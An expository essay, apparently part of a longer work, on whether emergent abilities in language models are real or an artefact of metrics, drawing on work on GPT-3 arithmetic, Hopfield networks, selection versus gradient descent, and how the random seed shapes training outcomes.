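# Emergent behaviour in learning systems, and whether it can be trusted without selection

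## What emergence, selection and validity mean here

Emergent behaviour in a machine-learning system is behaviour that nobody trained or designed the system to show. For example, networks trained only to continue text can write stories, solve some mathematics problems and produce computer programs. Such behaviour has no specification to test it against, so it is hard to know when to rely on it. One proposed answer comes from evolutionary biology. Evolution constantly produces side effects, and an eye or a wing is dependable because, over many generations, natural selection has removed the versions that worked badly. On this argument, emergent behaviour in a learning system deserves no trust until selection has removed the versions that work badly there too.

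Emergence, selection and validity all need defining. Researchers use "emergence" in several senses, it is debatable whether training a neural network is selection at all, and a behaviour can be valid in one respect but not in another.

### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next.

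Training starts from random parameters. At each position in the training text, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that comes next. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average of these numbers over a large amount of text is the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all a small step that way, and repeats the procedure many times.

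Developers call this first and longest stage pre-training. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) puts the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at more than 200 billion words, compared with the 30 to 110 million that a child encounters by age ten. After pre-training alone, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, and it can reproduce the abuse and bias in its data. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. The examples are typically instructions paired with the answers that the developers want. Training with rewards is called reinforcement learning. The model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely and the others less likely. The scorer is often a second network trained to predict which outputs people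 prefer. Its score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers want.

### Two senses of emergence

Emergence is a broad idea in physics. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) takes novelty as its defining feature, as when a piece of gold is shiny although a single gold atom is not. He says nobody has established whether the other features associated with emergence, such as unpredictability and sudden change, are necessary or sufficient for it. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that everything a neural network can do is emergent by such a broad standard, because programmers design only the network's simple structure and the learning algorithm.

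Most writing on language models uses "emergent" in one of two narrower senses. In the scaling sense, an emergent ability is absent in the smaller models of a family and present in the larger ones. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized this usage in 2022, and they also had in mind abilities that arrive suddenly and unpredictably. In the untrained-for sense, emergent behaviour is the behaviour defined at the outset, regardless of model size. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) gives copying as an example. Engineers once built a special mechanism into text-generating networks so that they could repeat passages from their input. Later language models copied without one, which researchers discovered by observing the models.

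Something can be emergent in either sense without being emergent in the other. Wei and colleagues counted instruction following among the abilities that only larger models show, yet developers train for it deliberately. OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board without being trained to do so or having to be made larger first.

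*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sorts claims of emergence into three kinds: sharp improvements in a particular ability as the model or its training data grows, abilities that developers did not specifically train for, and internal "world models", such as a network's representation of the Othello board. It finds the evidence for all three provocative but incomplete. In the Othello case, a later study described the supposed board model as a large bag of heuristics, and there is only weak evidence that the representation causes the network's correct predictions.

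They argue that claims of sharp improvement and claims of untrained ability rest on the same assumptions: the ability is new and general, does not come from memorised text or some other shortcut, is absent from simpler models, and is unexpected given the training data and the model's size. In September 2025 they concluded that nobody had conclusively verified any of these assumptions. Memorisation is a particular worry for behaviour that was not trained for, because the training text contains many sums, proofs and arguments, and a network may have had long practice at a task that no developer set. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "emergent" for cases in which the network has formed a compact internal description that explains its performance, and would not apply it to behaviour that training has in effect programmed. That standard is too strict for the question of trust, because a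 user needs to know whether the behaviour works, although its internal form may be a good clue to whether it will keep working.

### Selection and its by-products

Selection keeps or strengthens some variants and drops or weakens others according to their effects. Selection pressure is the criterion it uses, together with how strongly it acts. Biologists generally accept three conditions for natural selection, which Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects.

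Selection produces many traits that it did not select for. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, illustrate this with St Mark's in Venice, where the central dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome mounted on rounded arches produces spandrels, whether or not the builder wants them. In St Mark's, each spandrel holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher, and the design fits so well that the triangle can seem to exist for the sake of the picture. In biology, a by-product is a trait that exists because something else was selected, not because of its own effects. Gould and Lewontin remark that if blushing turned out to be a product of sexual selection, that would not explain why blood is red.

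By-products can still be useful. A pattern of chevrons recurs in the shells of many molluscs, and the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that it mostly does nothing. Some of the clams with coloured chevrons live buried in sediment, where nothing can see the pattern. But in one flattened species the chevrons are translucent windows in an otherwise opaque shell, and they let light through to the clam's symbiotic algae. A trait's present usefulness is therefore a poor guide to why it exists. A good fit to the environment doesn't prove selection either. Many sponges and corals have shapes well suited to the local current because the current moulds them as they grow.

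### Hopfield's network

Many kinds of order in physics arise without selection. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked whether computation might also arise this way, as a "spontaneous collective consequence" of many simple neurons interacting. According to *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of his work, he meant "emerge" in the physicist's sense, as the rigidity of a solid emerges from its atoms.

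Each neuron in Hopfield's model is either on (1) or off (0), and a connection of strength Tᵢⱼ runs from neuron j to neuron i. At random moments, a neuron adds up the strengths of its connections from all the neurons that are on. It switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold, usually zero, and off if the sum falls below it. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield raised Tᵢⱼ by one for every pattern in which neurons i and j agree and lowered it by one for every pattern in which they differ. Because these connections are equally strong in both directions, E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ, where Vᵢ is the state of neuron i, never rises when a neuron switches. The network therefore moves towards lower values of E until no neuron switches any more. As long as few patterns are stored, they are local minima of E, and a network that starts from a damaged copy of a pattern will usually repair it. The model has no explicit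 rule for repair, and the networks had not been selected for their ability to do it.

With 30 neurons and five stored patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when it started with at most five neurons wrong. From random starting points, about 85% of runs ended in a stored memory, about 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Recall errors became severe when the number of patterns exceeded about 0.15 times the number of neurons.

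This is evidence against the idea that only selection can make something compute correctly, but it is not a clean counterexample, because Hopfield picked a storage rule that suited his purpose and supposed that in a brain, experience or inheritance would have set the connections. The meaningless states also look very much like what we would expect if the argument from selection were right, since nothing had removed them.

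### Gradient descent compared with natural selection

In natural selection, the heritable traits of individuals in a population vary, and mutation supplies the variation without regard to what would help. Natural selection keeps whatever leaves more descendants. Nobody chooses this criterion, which is survival and reproduction in some environment. In gradient descent, the parameters of a single network change over time. The algorithm calculates each change from the slope of the loss, so the change already points towards improvement. It keeps the latest parameter values and builds the next step on them. Developers choose the criterion for training, which is a number, either the loss or a reward.

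Nolfi regards the two processes as qualitatively different because only one of them needs populations and reproduction. Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that selection needs neither. He considers it enough that a system's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that each state resembles recent ones closely enough for gains to accumulate. He illustrates this with a combination lock of 23 lettered wheels, an example adapted from Richard Dawkins. Random spinning, at one guess a second, would take about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time falls to about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces. Arthur also includes neural networks among his examples.

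A gradient step is not random, however, and Arthur's first condition asks for random variation. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, showed that in one limiting case this makes surprisingly little difference. They considered a single network and a blind procedure:

1. Add a small random number, with variance σ², to every parameter.
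2. Measure the resulting change in the loss, ΔU.
3. Accept the mutation with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), where β sets how strict the test is; otherwise restore the old parameters.
4. Repeat.

As the mutations become very small, the parameters x come to follow dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U plus random noise, where ∇U is the slope of the loss. Plain gradient descent follows dx/dt = −α∇U, where α is the learning rate. Averaged over many runs, the two are the same process, with α equal to βσ²/2. The proof covers only this simple scheme. Evolution does not reduce to plain gradient descent when populations exchange material or when the structure of the network itself mutates. Natural selection in the wild is closer to those cases.

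The same equations show why by-products persist. Let B be some feature of the network's behaviour that does not appear in the loss. By the chain rule, gradient descent changes B at the rate dB/dt = −α ∇B·∇U. This is zero only when the parameter changes that alter B are exactly perpendicular to those that lower the loss, which is rare in a network whose parameters each serve many purposes. B therefore usually changes as the loss falls. Once the loss stops falling, ∇U is close to zero and nothing pushes B back, unless the developers have added another penalty. The blind procedure also lets by-products persist, because it always accepts a mutation that alters B but leaves the loss unchanged (ΔU = 0).

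Evolution works similarly. Gould and Lewontin cite an analysis of mice in which selection on body size alone also changed brain size, in a regular proportion. They add that mildly harmful genes commonly spread through a whole population when selection against them is weak relative to the population's size. In both processes, selection removes a by-product only if it sufficiently reduces success on the criterion being selected for.

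It follows that behaviour that nobody trained for need not be a by-product. Nolfi argues that a network predicts the next words of a story better if it keeps track of what each character knows. If that is right, the ability lowers the loss and training favours it for that effect, even though no developer named it. Nolfi calls such abilities side effects, like walking and flying, but selection favoured flying because it helps an animal to reproduce. Unlike a by-product such as the chevrons on a buried clam, an ability of this kind has already had some of its failures removed, at least those that made the predictions worse.

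### Real, correct and intended

"Valid" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A behaviour is real if it is not an artefact of measurement. In 1976 the biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds three times, ten days apart. The returning males were less aggressive on the later visits, after the eggs had appeared, and Barash inferred that they had evolved to guard against rivals mainly before laying. Gould and Lewontin objected that the males may just have recognised the dummy. Barash had not tried the obvious test of showing the dummy to a male for the first time after laying. Part of the dispute over language models is similar, since some researchers attribute the sudden jumps in ability to the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score.

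A behaviour is correct if it reliably gets the task right. Hopfield's network behaves correctly when it settles into the stored pattern nearest to its starting point. When it settles into a state with no obvious meaning, the behaviour is still real but incorrect.

A behaviour is intended if designers and users want it. A pre-trained model that continues an abusive passage with more abuse may be predicting the text very accurately, but hardly any developers want this behaviour, and a large part of fine-tuning is meant to stop it.

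### The argument in premises

No single author seems to set out the whole argument from selection. The version below is reconstructed from claims held by different people, some of whom would reject its conclusion.

1. Training acts on a narrow criterion, such as the prediction of the next token, and yet yields many abilities that the criterion does not name. Nolfi holds this, and so does CSET.
2. A trait may exist because of selection on something else, and its present usefulness does not show that selection shaped it for that use. This is Gould and Lewontin's point.
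3. Success on a test does not by itself show that an ability is general. Krakauer and colleagues insist on this for language models.
4. Selection can build complex working traits in a reasonable time, where chance alone almost never would. Arthur argues this, following Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander.
5. Nothing other than selection does so. Gould and Lewontin ascribe a view close to this to Alfred Russel Wallace and August Weismann, who in their account made natural selection nearly omnipotent.
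6. Therefore emergent behaviour deserves no trust until selection has acted on that behaviour itself and removed what does not work.

The argument depends mostly on its least widely accepted claim, that only selection makes complex behaviour work. Gould and Lewontin wrote their paper against this claim, and Hopfield offered an alternative. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because someone who tests a model's outputs and throws away the bad ones is selecting too. If that is enough, the argument amounts to little more than advice to test before trusting, which few people would dispute. It becomes interesting if it means that selection must have shaped the system that produces the behaviour.

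Even then, the claim has two readings. On the empirical reading, unselected behaviour is unreliable because it fails more often, or in stranger ways, than behaviour that selection has worked on. Experiments can provide evidence for or against this. Seilacher's molluscs give it some support, because their chevrons vary much more where they have no function than where they have one. Hopfield's results show that unselected behaviour can be right most of the time (85%), but can also go wrong (10%) with nothing to correct it.

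On the normative reading, unselected behaviour cannot be right or wrong because it has no standard of correctness. The general idea comes from philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Neander, who derive functions from a history of selection, though it is disputed whether learning is the kind of selection that confers functions. No error rate could settle this. Hopfield's meaningless states count as errors, but this seems to be because Hopfield had decided which patterns the network should store, and a designer's decision is not a history of selection.

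How far a particular case bears on either reading depends on four questions:

1. What appeared, and was it emergent in the scaling sense, in the untrained-for sense, or in both?
2. What did the process select for, and did the behaviour itself make any difference to that criterion?
3. How did anyone check that the behaviour was valid, and was it real, correct or intended that they checked?
4. What follows for the argument, on its empirical reading and on its normative one?

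## Arithmetic in GPT-3 and the argument that emergence is a measurement artefact

GPT-3's arithmetic is a standard example of an ability that seemed to arrive suddenly. OpenAI trained models of different sizes to predict text, without setting arithmetic as a task. The larger models could still add and subtract three-digit numbers when prompted, while the smaller ones almost always failed. The ability looked emergent in both senses, because smaller models lacked it and nobody had trained for it. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford argued that the suddenness came from how people had scored the answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

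### The arithmetic curves

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered dozens of such cases from earlier work and concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Many of the cases use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model's parameters don't change. For each case, they plotted the score against the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOPs). The typical curve stays near random guessing over a wide range of scales and then rises well above it.

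The arithmetic curve comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many researchers contributed. The arithmetic test covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, which corresponds to the version with 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model family, jumped similarly at 68 billion parameters. The ability to do sums with four or five digits appeared only in the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters.

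Even a model's developers can misjudge why scores stay flat as models get larger. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected the network's architecture or its training objective. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without making the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

However, the same ability can appear at different scales in different models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this.

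They also saw that exact-match scoring, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right, could make steady progress look abrupt. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not moved. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because many occurred on classification tasks, where an answer cannot be partly correct.

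### How smooth progress can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a mathematical model. Suppose that the loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as a power law:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability p of the correct token is e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long and that a scorer uses exact match. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

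accuracy ≈ p^L,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, the two scores behave very differently:

| Chance p of a correct token | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
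| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

When p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the model makes two fewer mistakes per answer and its accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it again makes two fewer mistakes per answer, but its accuracy rises by 56 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the model had made almost no progress before a sudden breakthrough.

The curve of p^L bends upwards smoothly, and it looks like a jump partly because there are so few models to plot. Schaeffer and colleagues could query only four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so any gradual change between them will look abrupt.

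A small test set also hides the low end of the curve, because the lowest nonzero accuracy it can register is one divided by the number of questions. If each digit is a token, a model with p = 0.3 gets a whole five-digit answer right about once in 410 questions. This model has clearly learned something, since guessing digits at random would give p = 0.1, but it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On 10,000 questions it should get about 24 right, whereas a model that guessed at random would probably get none.

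The explanation is slightly different for multiple-choice tests, since the answer may be a single token. A question usually scores 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1, but raising it further to 0.99 has no effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind p^L are false, since errors are not independent and some tokens are harder than others. If a model got four sums in five entirely right and every digit of the rest wrong, its p would be 0.8. Its exact-match accuracy would also be 80%, whereas p^L predicts 33% for five-digit answers, and counting wrong digits would give a curve of the same shape as counting wrong answers. Only real outputs can show whether models behave more like this example or more like the formula.

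### Three tests of the explanation

In the most direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When only exact matches counted as correct, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with scale. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the output into the right answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with scale.

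They also generated more test questions and scored the answers by exact match again. All the models, including the smallest, now scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies, so the errors do not seem to have been concentrated in a few sums that the models could not do. This is strong evidence that the apparent emergence of arithmetic in GPT-3 was a measurement artefact, because the models and their answers were the same under both scoring methods.

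Outsiders had no access to other model families, so the researchers analysed published results for BIG-Bench. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an emergence score, dividing the difference between the best and worst results by the typical difference between results at neighbouring model sizes. The score is high when results jump once and otherwise change little from one size to the next. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Exact match and the usual multiple-choice score accounted for more than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities.

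The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schaeffer and colleagues do not compare it with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most emergent abilities will appear there whatever the cause. Their follow-up is better evidence. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Lower is better, and the score has no threshold that an answer must cross.

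They add a warning about chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some curves will jump by luck. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, although these figures multiply to about 88,000.)

In the last test, the researchers set out to produce apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported it. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead measured the share of images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. This proves that a metric alone can produce apparent emergence, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

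Schaeffer and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how much they have established. When discussing earlier work, they call the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In their conclusion, they say that language models may well have such abilities, but that the ones claimed so far are probably a mirage.

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

The mathematical model assumes that loss on the task in question falls smoothly, but the evidence for smooth scaling is mostly about average loss over a large body of text. That average could fall smoothly even if every skill were learned abruptly, as long as different skills were learned at different times. A smooth average therefore doesn't show that arithmetic, or any other particular skill, improved smoothly.

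In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, keeping the data, tokens and architecture the same. They tested the models on 12 sets of English and Chinese questions and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so size seemed to matter only through its effect on the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) later reported that this link between loss and ability holds across changes of scale, architecture and tokenizer, as long as the pre-training data stays the same.

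On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (mathematics word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score.

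The Brier score did improve before the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, but Du and colleagues point out that it can improve without any progress on the task. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead always gives each option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, though it has learned nothing about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows some knowledge of the answers.

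Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made emergence disappear. They suspect that the published scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on these tasks. The smooth curve would then mostly show smaller models learning to spread their guesses, and the ability would still have appeared only in the largest model. Even if that suspicion is wrong, a continuous metric can be as misleading as exact match if it gives credit for something other than the ability.

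This reply has three limits. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the multiple-choice examinations and scored GSM8K by exact match, so their results do not bear on the explanation of GPT-3's arithmetic. Their curves also bend at the threshold and then rise gradually rather than jumping. The value of 2.2 is specific to their text and tokens, so it cannot be applied to another model family.

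On the evidence so far, the metric explains most of the suddenness in GPT-3's arithmetic, while on the examinations there seems to be a real range of scale over which nothing relevant improves. There may still be hidden progress in that range, since some small networks make such progress before their accuracy suddenly changes. A curve with one training run per size also cannot separate the effect of scale from luck, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different abilities.

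### In-context learning as the explanation

Other researchers accept that large models do better but question what has emerged. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. According to *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), Lu and colleagues ran about 1,000 experiments in 2024 and found that the tasks models can solve from examples overlap heavily with those that instruction-tuned models can solve without examples. They inferred a common mechanism, in which instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning without explicit examples, and in-context learning grows more powerful with scale until it suffices for a given task.

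Three of the same researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, extended this work in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with the untuned originals, which received solved examples in their prompts. Performance in the two settings was significantly correlated across tasks. They conclude that an instruction-tuned model is still limited by what it learned in pre-training, and that larger models are better at extracting what they learned.

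GPT-3's arithmetic fits this account easily, since the prompts contained solved examples, but the account explains little about why abilities seem to appear suddenly. A capacity that grows gradually could reach the level a task requires at a particular model size, and exact-match scoring would then make the change look more abrupt than it was. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in-context learning need not improve abruptly. The account reduces a long list of surprising abilities to in-context learning, which is still emergent in the sense that developers did not design pre-training to produce it.

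The account matters more for how well the ability generalises. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite earlier work in which instruction-tuned models struggled with addition in base 9, which uses the same procedure as ordinary addition but appears far less often in the training text. A model that had learned to add in general should manage both. A model can therefore be highly accurate on ordinary sums while still depending on familiar cases.

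### How far ahead anyone can predict

If a metric creates the suddenness, a better metric ought to make abilities predictable. This has turned out to be only partly true.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found, like Du and colleagues, that a continuous metric did not remove emergence on MMLU, nor on a test of common-sense questions. They looked for a different early sign. When they fine-tuned weak models on a task, the scores kept the same shape, flat and then rising, but the bend moved towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. They described performance as

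A · max(E − ℓ, 0) + B,

where ℓ is the pre-training loss and E is the loss at which the ability appears. They then modelled E as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C.

Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning. On four tests, the forecast came within 0.1 of the true loss. In the best cases, it worked for models with up to four times the compute of those used to make it. That range is useful but too short for GPT-3's arithmetic. The largest GPT-3 model took about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter version, so a forecast from the smaller models would not have extended to the size at which the ability to do four- and five-digit sums appeared.

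This result also bears on selection. Fine-tuning selects for a task directly, but a few hundred examples were often enough to bring out an ability that a model had seemed to lack. This suggests that pre-training had already produced much of the ability and that fine-tuning needed to add only a little.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance follows a predictable trend. They found a linear relationship between performance and a simple transformation of the loss in 18 tasks, or 39%. On the remaining 28, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or improved sharply only at larger scales. Only the last of these patterns looks like the emergence that Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain.

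The trends also depended on the details of the experiments. Measuring the loss on a different body of text could reverse which of two training sets appeared better. One test of common-sense questions showed an up-and-down curve in one laboratory's experiments and a clean trend in another's, which differed in the number of answer choices and other details. Lourie and colleagues say that their findings describe current practice and that better methods may fix these problems.

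Work from 2026 mostly agrees with them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) and *Small-Scale Experiments* report that well-chosen metrics help with prediction but do not fully solve the problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law when researchers control how they train the models, but frequently departs from it when the models come from different training pipelines.

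The most promising recent method changes the difficulty of the questions but not the scoring. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some words masked, and varied the amount. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored almost zero without it. Without hints, one family of models stayed at the noise floor on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model above 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored more than 7%.

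More help acted much like more scale, so the researchers fitted one curve to both and read off its value at zero help. In a variant of the method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, this variant predicted the GSM8K accuracy of a model with a thousand times as much compute (25.9%) to within 3 percentage points. The prediction from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

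This supports the idea behind the mirage argument more convincingly than a change of metric does, because it avoids Du and colleagues' objection. The models still have to get the final answer right, and those that scored zero without help differ from one another in an orderly way. But the method needs a test with known solutions. It lets van Adrichem and colleagues forecast when models will manage a task that somebody has already thought of, but it doesn't help with behaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

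### What the metric decides about validity

Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic changed the shape of the curve, but the sums that the largest model got right were still right. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about whether the improvement was sudden and whether anyone could have predicted it. They did not argue that the models cannot do the tasks, though the word "mirage" can suggest that.

Exact match may also be the right metric even where it makes gradual improvement look sudden, because an invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong. At p = 0.9, the model in the worked example makes only half a mistake per answer on average, but 41% of its answers are wrong. Token edit distance also measures numerical closeness poorly, since it treats 91,342 and 11,343 as equally near to 11,342. It is useful for detecting progress but not for deciding whether to rely on the result. Partial credit makes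 more sense for a translation or a summary, which is still useful with one poor word. Snell and colleagues make a similar point about policy, where the measure people care about is often all-or-nothing.

The effect grows with the length of the answer. With p = 0.99, a five-token answer is right 95% of the time, but one that needs a hundred correct tokens in a row is right only 37% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require p = 0.9995. Someone who uses a model for long calculations can therefore see a sudden, real improvement in its usefulness even though the error rate per token has fallen smoothly.

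Training reduces the loss on each token, so it rewards partial progress even while the accuracy curve is flat. In the worked example, the total loss on a five-digit answer is about 11.5 when the model guesses digits at random and about 3.5 when p reaches 0.5. Roughly 70% of the removable loss has gone by then, but exact-match accuracy is still only 3%. If the training text contained enough sums to matter, gradient descent was favouring better arithmetic long before it showed up in whole-answer scores. The improving loss that Wei and colleagues found in small models fits this. Arithmetic would then be unlike the chevrons on a buried clam, because it lowered the loss, which is what training was selecting for.

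The abrupt appearance of a behaviour is therefore poor evidence that it arose without selection, and a poor reason for distrust on the empirical reading of the argument from selection. But selection for predicting text did not make the sums reliable either. It favoured whatever predicted the digits in the training data, and the trouble with base 9 suggests that this was not always a general method of adding. The case has little bearing on the normative reading, because the rules of arithmetic determine whether a sum is correct, whatever the history of the model that produced it.

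## Identical training runs that end with different abilities

Most scaling curves show only one trained model per size, so part of any jump between two sizes may be luck.

Chance affects training through random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called the random seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In pre-training, the seed usually determines the initial values of the parameters and the order in which the network processes the training text. Two runs with different seeds therefore start with different parameters and update them differently, even when everything else is identical, including the data, the size of the network and the length of training.

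### Two clusters of scores

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much the seed matters by training hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. For one task, addition, the networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, written backwards and with hints that marked each digit's position, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At each size, the researchers trained 200 networks that differed only in their seed.

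At many network sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high. As the networks got wider or deeper, the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size.

An invented example shows how this affects a scaling curve. Suppose that every run scores either 5% or 95%, and that only the chance of success changes with size. Two teams each train three models per size and average the results:

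| Model size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | Most common score | Team A's average | Team B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 46% | 5% | 35% | 35% |
| 4 | 55% | 55% | 95% | 65% | 95% |
| 5 | 70% | 68% | 95% | 65% | 95% |
| 6 | 90% | 86% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Team A would report steady progress and Team B would report a breakthrough, although they used the same recipe. A third team with only one model per size would see a single clean jump about 40% of the time, and the jump could come at any of five places. In nearly all the other cases, its curve would go up and come down again at least once. Using the same seed at every size would not help, because the initial values a seed produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a large one.

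Exact-match scoring can exaggerate a split like this, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous metric. For each sum, they took the loss on the worst-predicted token of the answer, then averaged these losses over the test. The runs still formed two clusters, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation does not account for the split.

The ability also requires a minimum network size, though this can be well below the size at which a typical run succeeds. In the series that varied depth, highly successful runs first appeared, abruptly, at three layers. On a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, single-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on, but all failed on sequences twice as long, however wide they were.

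Average performance on counting also followed a U-shaped curve, falling as networks got wider and then rising again. The successful runs kept improving with width, but the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded. Lourie and colleagues found several tasks on which performance fell with scale or changed direction, and random differences between runs may explain some of these results.

### Multiple-choice questions and English grammar

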